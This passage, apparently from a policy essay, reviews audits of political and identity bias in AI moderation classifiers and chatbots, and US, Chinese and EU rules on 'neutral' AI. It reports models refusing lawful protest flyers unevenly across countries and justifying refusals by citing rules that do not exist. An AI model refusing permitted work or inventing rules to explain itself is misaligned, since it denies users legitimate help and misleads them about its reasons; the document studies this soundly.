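Fasching and Lelkes (2025) did this with seven systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. Three were dedicated moderation tools (Perspective and the OpenAI and Mistral classifiers), and four were general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The researchers assembled more than 1.3 million sentences from templates. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase, usually followed by a call for exclusion or harm. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences. The researchers also included positive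 and neutral sentences to see whether the systems flagged harmless text.

The systems scored each sentence from 0 to 1. Hateful sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.82 and those about race 0.79, while the same sentences about ideological groups averaged 0.56. This pattern resembles the usual hate speech rule, which protects race and sexual orientation but not political opinion. If a company has adopted such a rule, the rule requires lower scores for ideological groups, so anyone who objects to those scores should object to the rule.

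The systems scored hate against particular groups very differently. Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored 0.417 on OpenAI's classifier and 0.943 on Mistral's. Mistral's classifier also averaged 0.943 across all groups, so this score does not show that it gives progressives special protection. The systems' scores do not share a common scale, so a platform could block text at 0.4 with one system and at 0.95 with another and remove similar posts.

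Comparisons within one system are more informative. OpenAI's classifier gave the sentences an average score of 0.814 when they were about Christians, nearly twice its score for "woke people". OpenAI's definition of hate lists religion but not ideology, so this gap also fits that definition. A test for partisan bias would compare similar political labels, such as "socialists" and "libertarians", within the same system.

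Fasching and Lelkes gave the general models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see what each model would classify as hate speech without one. A platform that supplied a detailed policy might get more consistent results. The systems also date from about 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Harmless text that classifiers flag

Base rates also drop out if researchers test only text that breaks no rule. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested Perspective, Llama Guard and moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on text that its labels marked as harmless. For tools that flag text, they measured what they call speech suppression for each group *i*:

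suppression of *i* = share of harmless text about *i* that a tool flags / share of all harmless text that it flags

A score of 1 means the tool makes this mistake equally often for the group and for text in general. A score of 2 means it makes the mistake twice as often for the group. For tools that return only scores, the researchers compared typical scores in a similar way.

Critics on both the left and the right would find grounds for complaint in the results. The tools were more likely to suppress harmless text about most of the nine groups tested, including white people and men. On social media posts and comments, Llama Guard had a suppression score of 2.33 for white people, and Anthropic's tool had a score of 1.97. On material closer to what people ask AI models to write, such as film and television plots, OpenAI's tool scored 5.05 for men. Text about straight people and Christians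 was mostly unaffected, though this varied between tools. Every tool was more likely to suppress harmless text about non-Christian religions.

The researchers also read 50 wrongly flagged or highly scored social media texts for each tool. Of these, 42 of the texts from OpenAI's tool and 35 from Anthropic's involved politics, but only 6 from Perspective did. The researchers recorded whether a text was political but not which side it favoured, so these tools may restrict political argument from all sides equally, or they may restrict one side's arguments more.

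Some of the apparent mistakes depend on what counts as harmless. Proebsting and colleagues treated plot summaries as harmless if they were suitable for a film with an American PG-13 rating, a standard that a developer with a stricter policy might reject. Google's tool has categories for politics and religion, so a high score can simply mean that the tool identified the subject. Plots about men may also contain more shootings than plots about other groups.

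The researchers tested short phrases in which only the group's name changed, to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the story. OpenAI had trained its tool on similar templates, and the tool's suppression scores on these phrases were at or near 0 for most groups, but 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. The name alone can therefore trigger a flag, and training against stereotypes about one group does not automatically remove stereotypes about another.

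In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) examined the harder case of reclaimed slurs, such as the word for lesbians in the Brazilian post that Meta removed. They tested Perspective and eight AI models on 300 posts, 100 each for one slur against Black people, one against gay people and one against women. Annotators from the relevant communities had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses.

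The systems agreed poorly with the annotators. Overall agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, and for the slur against Black people nearly every system scored below 0. WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though its developers designed it for chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

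The classifiers' written policies help show whether the fault lies in the rule or its application. Llama Guard's hate category requires content to demean or dehumanise people. A proud use of a slur does neither, so flagging it misapplies the rule. ShieldGemma, a classifier from Google, has a hate speech policy that names racial slurs, so the wording may encourage the mistake. When Chance and Chang added a statement to that policy that reclaimed language was not a violation, ShieldGemma's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change helped, but it also made the classifier more lenient towards abuse.

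The comparison was somewhat unfair to classifiers such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, which received only the text, whereas the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group. A careful human moderator who knew nothing about the author might also have removed some of the posts. The results suggest that the mistakes affect Black users more, but whether this helps a political party is a separate question.

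### Protest flyers in ten jurisdictions

These audits tested how systems judge existing text, while the Oversight Board's study, published in July 2026, tested what AI models would write. In March the board sent seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It repeated each request five times and obtained 13,524 usable responses.

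Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of the authorities. The other five jurisdictions, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. When the board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. There was no comparable gap for other requests. Models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and refused more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence against either.

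The average conceals large differences between models in how often they refused to write the flyers and limericks:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

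GPT-5.2 refused many requests but was even-handed, while Llama 4 Maverick refused fewer overall but was uneven. Google made both an even-handed model and an uneven one, so a single company policy is unlikely to explain the results.

Local law doesn't fully explain them either. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for material critical of Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions.

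Models often justified their refusals by citing rules that do not seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey. In one refusal, it described a ban on such material that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited a similar rule when it refused three of five flyers against President Xi of China, but it also wrote every flyer against Trump. The board warns that a model's explanation is not a reliable account of why it refused. A user who believed the explanation would think the company had a rule that treated all political figures alike, although the model treated them differently for unknown reasons.

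The models' opinions complicate any claim that they favour repressive governments. When they answered, they were more likely to say that a user should support a permissive government than a restrictive one. But they were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for the permissive jurisdictions. On China, the DeepSeek models advised against every protest.

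The board could not determine why the refusals differed. It suggests that models may have absorbed patterns from their training data, that later safety training may have had side effects, or that companies may have deliberately imposed restrictions. The wording of the requests may also have mattered. The board wrote that there was a protest in, for example, Thailand, and then asked for a flyer, without mentioning that it was writing from Australia. A model might therefore infer that the user would hand out the flyer in Thailand and risk prison. Consistent with this, models refused flyers more often than limericks.

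If the reason is danger to the user, the requests are not alike and some difference in treatment is justified. A model could warn the user and ask where the protest would take place. But the danger would not justify inventing a worldwide ban on criticising leaders.

All ten models date from 2025 or early 2026, and several of the companies have since released newer ones. The percentages describe behaviour in March 2026, and the test would have to be repeated to show whether it has changed. The pattern is political but not partisan in the American sense, since the governments that benefited include a communist one and a Gulf monarchy.

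### Differences by location and subject

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested whether a user's own location or language affects refusals, which the board did not. They translated 1,118 sensitive questions and statements into 13 languages and sent them to 15 models, using connections in 12 countries to reach the online ones. They collected over 700,000 replies and presented the results at a security conference in February 2026.

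The researchers distinguished "hard moderation", an outright refusal, from "soft moderation", which includes evasion, heavy disclaimers and objections to what the user said. On average, models moderated 53% of replies to hateful statements, 17% of replies about politics and 13% of those about religion. Outright refusals made up a small part of the figure for hate, at 8.5%.

The wide definition of soft moderation makes these figures hard to interpret. In one example, a user said that gay people were a burden to society, and Gemini strongly disagreed and gave reasons. Lipphardt and colleagues counted this as moderation because the model had not engaged with the user's view on the user's terms. But the model withheld nothing the user had asked for. Counting disagreement as moderation makes agreement with the user the neutral baseline, and Raz's objection to choosing one baseline over others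 applies here too. The choice has a large effect, since the researchers' own classifier found soft moderation in 54% of replies, while two commercial models they used for the same task found it in 16% and 17%.

The comparison between countries also has a base-rate problem. Connections from Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. Only DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 were available there, because OpenAI and Google did not serve the country. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated the most of any model in the study and GPT-4.1 the least, so Russia's high rate may reflect which companies operate there rather than how any model treats Russians.

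Comparing one model's behaviour across locations avoids this difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of replies to statements about German politics when the connection came from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. It is hard to think of a political motive for that order, so the unequal behaviour may be unintended.

A motive for uneven moderation is easier to identify when the subject is China. DeepSeek's online service moderated 47% of replies to material about China, compared with 20% for the other online models. On religion in China, it moderated 41.4% of replies, while GPT-4o-mini moderated 1.7%. The Chinese government requires models to follow official values, so a biased rule is the more likely explanation for these differences.

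### Both sides of the same argument

The most direct test of partisan bias is to ask a model to argue each side of a dispute. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) did this with six chatbots in early 2024 for the think tank The Future of Free Speech. They asked for the main arguments behind controversial claims, such as the claim that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments, and for Facebook posts on both sides. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. They generally wrote for one side but not the other, although the researchers call their evidence of this anecdotal. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

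Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts in a larger test in August and September 2025. Grok 4 accepted all of them, Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1 accepted 95%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 accepted 53%. Acceptance rates rose for all three companies that the think tank had also tested in 2024, from 46% to 91% for Google, from 36% to 73% for Anthropic and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI, though the 2025 test used more prompts.

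Most models explained an argument more often than they wrote a post promoting it. Claude Sonnet 4 set out the arguments every time but wrote only 58% of the Facebook posts, up from none in 2024. Only the two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, ever refused to set out arguments, and they did so on subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre, the Uyghurs and Taiwan.

The 2025 results show that models refused less, but they are not broken down by political side, and a model's total refusals do not show whether it favours one side. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 17 of the 40 Facebook posts. Suppose, for illustration, that the posts formed 20 pairs, each with one post from the left and one from the right, and that the model declined both posts in three pairs and only one post in 11. The three double refusals would not be evidence of favouritism. Nor would the 11 single refusals if they split six to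 five between the two sides. A ten-to-one split would also leave the total at 17, but it would be hard to attribute to luck, because a model with no lean would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

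## Who decides when governments require neutral AI

Users who find a company's rules biased can, at least in principle, leave it more easily than they could leave a state, which is one reason philosophers developed their tests of neutrality for governments. Since 2025 the US government has written its own account of neutral AI, first as a condition for selling models to federal agencies and then as a proposed reading of consumer protection law. China and the European Union, by contrast, regulate harmful content without claiming to be politically neutral.

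### Buying only neutral models

The White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July, allows federal agencies to buy only large language models developed under two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

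This definition requires neutrality but makes an exception for disclosure. A model with strong political leanings is hardly a "nonpartisan tool", but its developer may not have broken the ban on ideological judgements if users can readily see those judgements. The order also directs officials to let vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything.

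The order describes three failures by AI models it doesn't name. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for people of other races. A third asserted that nobody should misgender a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The pictures were factually wrong, and testers could show the unequal treatment of white people by making the same request about different races. The third answer is a moral judgement, so a test of factual accuracy can't show that it is wrong, even though most people would find it absurd.

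The order's description of DEI goes well beyond such cases to include "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Suppose a federal personnel officer asks a model why black applicants get fewer interviews. A truthful answer might have to discuss unconscious bias as one possible explanation, along with the evidence for and against it. A cautious vendor might train the model to leave it out, which would satisfy the order's neutrality principle but make the answer less truthful.

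The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued the detailed guidance that December. Its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), covers every language model agencies buy, except in national security systems, where it only encourages agencies to follow the principles. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

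Agencies must ask every vendor for its usage policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask what kinds of output the vendor's safety filters restrict, how the model performs on matched political prompts, and whether the vendor has changed it to comply with the rules of any other government, including a US state. Officials can therefore now examine a vendor's harm taxonomy before they buy. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and, under the order, have to pay for removing the model. But Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to weak scrutiny.

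The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, has proposed stricter terms. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the agency's drafts from March and June 2026. The March draft would have barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of a company's own discretionary policies. This ban could have overridden much of a harm taxonomy. In June, GSA dropped it but strengthened the neutrality clause, so that contractors would have to "ensure" compliance instead of making commercial efforts to comply.

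The June draft would let GSA run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks, and GSA would have to reveal the benchmarks only if it used the results against a contractor. Secret questions make it harder for a vendor to train a model just to pass. But whoever writes the questions decides what neutrality means in practice, and vendors could not know the standard in advance. That secrecy would count against the draft under Kaye's test of legality, which requires a rule to be public and precise.

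The OMB memorandum and GSA's June draft leave out the words "such as DEI". That makes their wording more even-handed, although the president's order still contains the example and a long explanation of why he objects to DEI.

### Steering as deception

The White House order covers only the government's own purchases. In it, Trump wrote that officials should be wary of regulating how models sold to private customers work. A second order, in December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement that would apply this ban to companies that steer their models' answers.

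Two law firms have set out the FTC's reasoning, in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) and an analysis by Steptoe. It has four steps:

1. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems. They thereby represent, explicitly and implicitly, that the systems will pursue users' objectives as accurately as the technology allows.
2. Consumers reasonably expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. The FTC cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time.
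3. A company breaks that expectation if it deliberately steers answers towards an objective that users did not request and would not expect.
4. If the company does not disclose this, it is probably misleading consumers about something that matters to them, which is deception under Section 5.

The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to a factual question, "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". Errors caused by the technology's limits do not count, but a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur.

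The argument is strongest when a question has a known answer. If a student asks for a picture of the men who signed the US Constitution and a model has been trained to vary people's race, the student gets a false picture and may not realise it. The argument is weaker for a request such as a joke about an ethnic group, because no joke is the accurate one. A model that openly declines has not misled the user about what it did, but silently writing a milder joke is closer to the FTC's concern, since the user may think it is the best the model can produce.

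The proposal could still affect the hate and discrimination categories in a harm taxonomy. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that, according to the FTC, companies might break the law by training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against specific groups.

A company could avoid liability by telling users that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they ask for or expect. The notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change their expectations, so a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The FTC gives little guidance on what would qualify. For example, it may be unclear whether a statement that the model complies with anti-discrimination law would.

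The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on August 31, 2026, a month after the comment deadline. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law, and a court could reject that interpretation.

### The claim about Colorado

The FTC's main example of a state law that may require deception is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original act required companies to avoid outputs that could produce a disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate burden on one group even if nobody intends it. Colorado has since revised the act, but the FTC objects that companies may still be liable when customers use their products in ways that lead to discrimination. A developer might therefore alter its model's answers about job applicants or borrowers to reduce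 the risk of liability.

When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) said that the act "appears to coerce companies" into advancing Colorado's ideological objectives. It argued that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict, even though the FTC Act does not expressly override state laws.

The proposal's exception for disclosure weakens this argument. If a prominent notice prevents deception, a company can adjust its model to comply with Colorado's law and satisfy federal law by telling users that it has done so. Steptoe's lawyers point to this option. The two laws would clearly conflict only if Colorado required the adjustment and prohibited the notice. The FTC could reply that state pressure makes undisclosed steering more likely and so obstructs the purpose of federal law, but that is harder to prove than a direct contradiction.

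The FTC also assumes that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes this. A hiring model trained on the decisions of managers who underrated women will also score women too low, so correcting it could improve its predictions of who would do the job well. But if two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender that forces equal approval rates may predict repayment less accurately. Whether an adjustment distorts the facts therefore has to be checked case by case.

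### Whether the proposal polices viewpoints

Supporters have a reasonable concern about hidden influence. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical advice. Newspaper readers can usually learn a paper's politics from its reputation, but a user who gets one answer from a chatbot has nothing to compare it with. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called the problem the "subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The commission approved the proposal by two votes to none.

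Critics answer that the FTC has an ideology of its own. In *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026), an advocacy group calls the proposal "classic viewpoint discrimination", meaning that the government would restrict speech because of the opinion it expresses. The online publication Tech Policy Press has carried the same criticism. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, has also made it, so the objection doesn't come only from progressives.

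A joint comment by the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) makes the charge in most detail. The FTC's proposal warns against correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'", both progressive goals. In the groups' view, the FTC "identifies one side of a contested political debate and marks it as disfavored". They warn that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety. They accept that the government may choose which models to buy, but object to applying a similar list of disfavoured ideas to everyone else's models.

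The groups compare the proposal to a rule that newspapers must either change their editorial practices or carry a permanent warning that they put ideology before accuracy. This comparison is persuasive for a chatbot that writes essays, but less so for software that ranks job applicants. The ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties organisation, notes in its own comment that some uses of AI models are protected speech and others are not. Colorado's law mainly concerns decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and loans, so its critics and defenders may be arguing about a different kind of system from the FTC's example.

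The joint comment also disputes the FTC's view of what consumers expect. The FTC cites no survey on the question, and in its footnotes it quotes xAI advertising Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic advertising Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Users who see those advertisements could conclude that companies build their models around different priorities, but they might still not guess what "safe" means for a particular request.

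Free Press also takes a side in this dispute. Jindia and colleagues defend laws against disparate impact as essential to civil rights, while many conservatives think that equality requires only that nobody discriminates on purpose. But Free Press's charge that the FTC is policing a viewpoint doesn't depend on who is right about equality. The same charge would apply to a government that punished companies for omitting systemic racism from their models' answers.

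### Testing the American rules by their own standard

The executive order's aim is hard to defend as neutral. A general ban on ideological dogma could apply to any side, but the order calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and gives no example from the right. Its supporters can answer that the order responds to the known failures, which involved DEI. That explains why the order uses DEI as an example, but not why it treats systemic racism as part of an ideology instead of a claim that evidence could support or refute.

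The order's justification is stronger where it depends on accuracy, because progressives and conservatives can both object to a false picture of the Founding Fathers. The justification becomes partisan where it assumes that one side's explanation of racial inequality is a distortion. The order would burden developers of left-leaning models more, but so would an even-handed rule if more models lean left.

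The FTC's rule is broader than its examples. According to Steptoe's analysis, the FTC's list of possible motives for steering also includes public pressure and a developer's own policy preferences, so the rule could cover a model slanted to the right. A good test would be a company that secretly removed discussion of systemic racism from its public chatbot in the hope of winning federal contracts. By the FTC's reasoning, that company has steered its answers towards an undisclosed ideological objective. If the FTC pursued a company that had steered its answers towards equity but refused to pursue this one, it would be applying its rule in a partisan way. It would also have to explain why complying with the president's wishes excuses steering when complying with a state's wishes does not.

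### Chinese and European categories

China's 2023 measures on generative AI, by contrast, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and equality. A national standard for the security of these services, in force since November 2025, includes this requirement in a harm taxonomy of 31 risks under five headings. The first heading is violations of core socialist values and the second is discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and failures of reliability in sensitive uses such as medical information.

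The first heading in China's standard includes inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and damaging the country's image, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. The standard thus groups politics with harms that appear on nearly every Western list, whereas Singapore's technology agency gave politics its own category. If a developer reports a low rate of "values violations", its model may rarely produce pornography, rarely criticise the government, or both. The discrimination heading looks more familiar, since it covers traits such as ethnicity, belief, nationality, sex, age and health.

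The 2024 technical document behind the standard also sets targets for refusals. Developers must compile at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit discourages developers from blocking every political subject, but the state still decides which answers are acceptable.

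The European Union's Digital Services Act leaves more of the definition to ordinary criminal law. It requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risk that their services spread content that is illegal under EU or member state law, including illegal hate speech. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Many countries also protect other groups. The act's duty applies to an AI model only when the model is part of a service the act covers, as with a chatbot built into a large social network.

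| Rule | Whom it binds | What it treats as objectionable | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Untruthful answers; undisclosed ideological judgements, with DEI as the example | The agency buying the model |
| FTC proposal | Companies marketing AI to consumers | Undisclosed steering away from what users expect | The FTC, then the courts |
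| Chinese security standard | Public generative AI services in China | Violations of core socialist values, discrimination and three other groups of risks | Chinese regulators |
| EU duty on illegal content | Very large platforms and search engines | Speech that EU or national law prohibits | Courts and national authorities, with the European Commission supervising the platforms |

China's standard is not meant to be neutral in any of the three senses. It aims to protect the ruling party's authority, its justification depends on that authority being legitimate, and it burdens dissidents far more than the party's supporters. These are not defects if the standard is judged by its own goal of political security. The discrimination heading could be neutral in aim if China applied it alone, but a complaint that officials mistreat an ethnic minority could also count as damaging national unity.

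The European duty is more neutral in aim and justification, at least where it covers incitement to violence, because supporters of rival parties can accept preventing violence as a reason. It is less neutral where people dispute what counts as "hatred". A party that campaigns against immigration will probably come closer to breaking such laws than its rivals, so the duty may not be neutral in effect. Countries also prohibit different speech, and a platform that wants one rule for all of Europe has an incentive to follow the strictest law. Still, these laws are public, and someone who thinks a post was lawful can rely on earlier court decisions. No comparable body of decisions explains what counts as an "ideological dogma" in an AI model.

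### Disclosure instead of neutrality

The order, the FTC and several of the FTC's critics all give disclosure an important role. The three digital rights groups suggest requiring model cards, short factual summaries of how a developer built and tested a model. They also think a law requiring commercial developers to publish their system prompts might survive a constitutional challenge, because the text already exists and publishing it doesn't require anyone to take a side. They cite a 2026 study by Anna Neumann and colleagues in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts.

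The groups differ from the FTC over what a company should have to disclose. Under the FTC's proposal, a company might have to say that it ranks an ideological objective above users' wishes, though many developers would deny doing this. A factual disclosure would give the wording of the hate rule, the characteristics it protects, the threshold for refusal, and examples of requests on each side of the line. A conservative and a progressive could then debate whether the rule is fair with the same understanding of what it says.

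For harm taxonomies, disclosure is a better legal requirement than neutrality. A regulator can check whether a company has published its definition of hate speech without deciding which definition is correct. To enforce neutrality, the regulator would have to choose a baseline, and Raz argues that no choice of baseline is neutral.

However, disclosure protects people mainly when they can switch to another product or challenge the decision. China publishes its political categories, but this does little for a citizen who has no lawful alternative. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software can't choose another model either. Laws against discrimination and incitement would therefore still be necessary.

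Published rules may also differ from what a model does. In the Oversight Board's tests of protest flyers, models cited rules against criticising leaders but applied them inconsistently. Publishing a system prompt would not reveal a tendency that a model acquired in training. Developers would therefore have to publish test results as well, but the three digital rights groups think current benchmarks are too flawed for a law to require. Vendors that test their own models can also choose questions that those models handle well.

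A published taxonomy can make political pressure easier, because officials who dislike a category can see which one to attack. The groups call this informal pressure "jawboning" and fear that the FTC's vague terms would encourage it. Limiting the FTC to enforcing specific, checkable promises would reduce that risk. If a company advertises that its hate rule protects all religions equally, but its model mocks Christians and refuses to mock Muslims in otherwise identical requests, the FTC could treat the advertisement as false without deciding whether a model should mock either religion.
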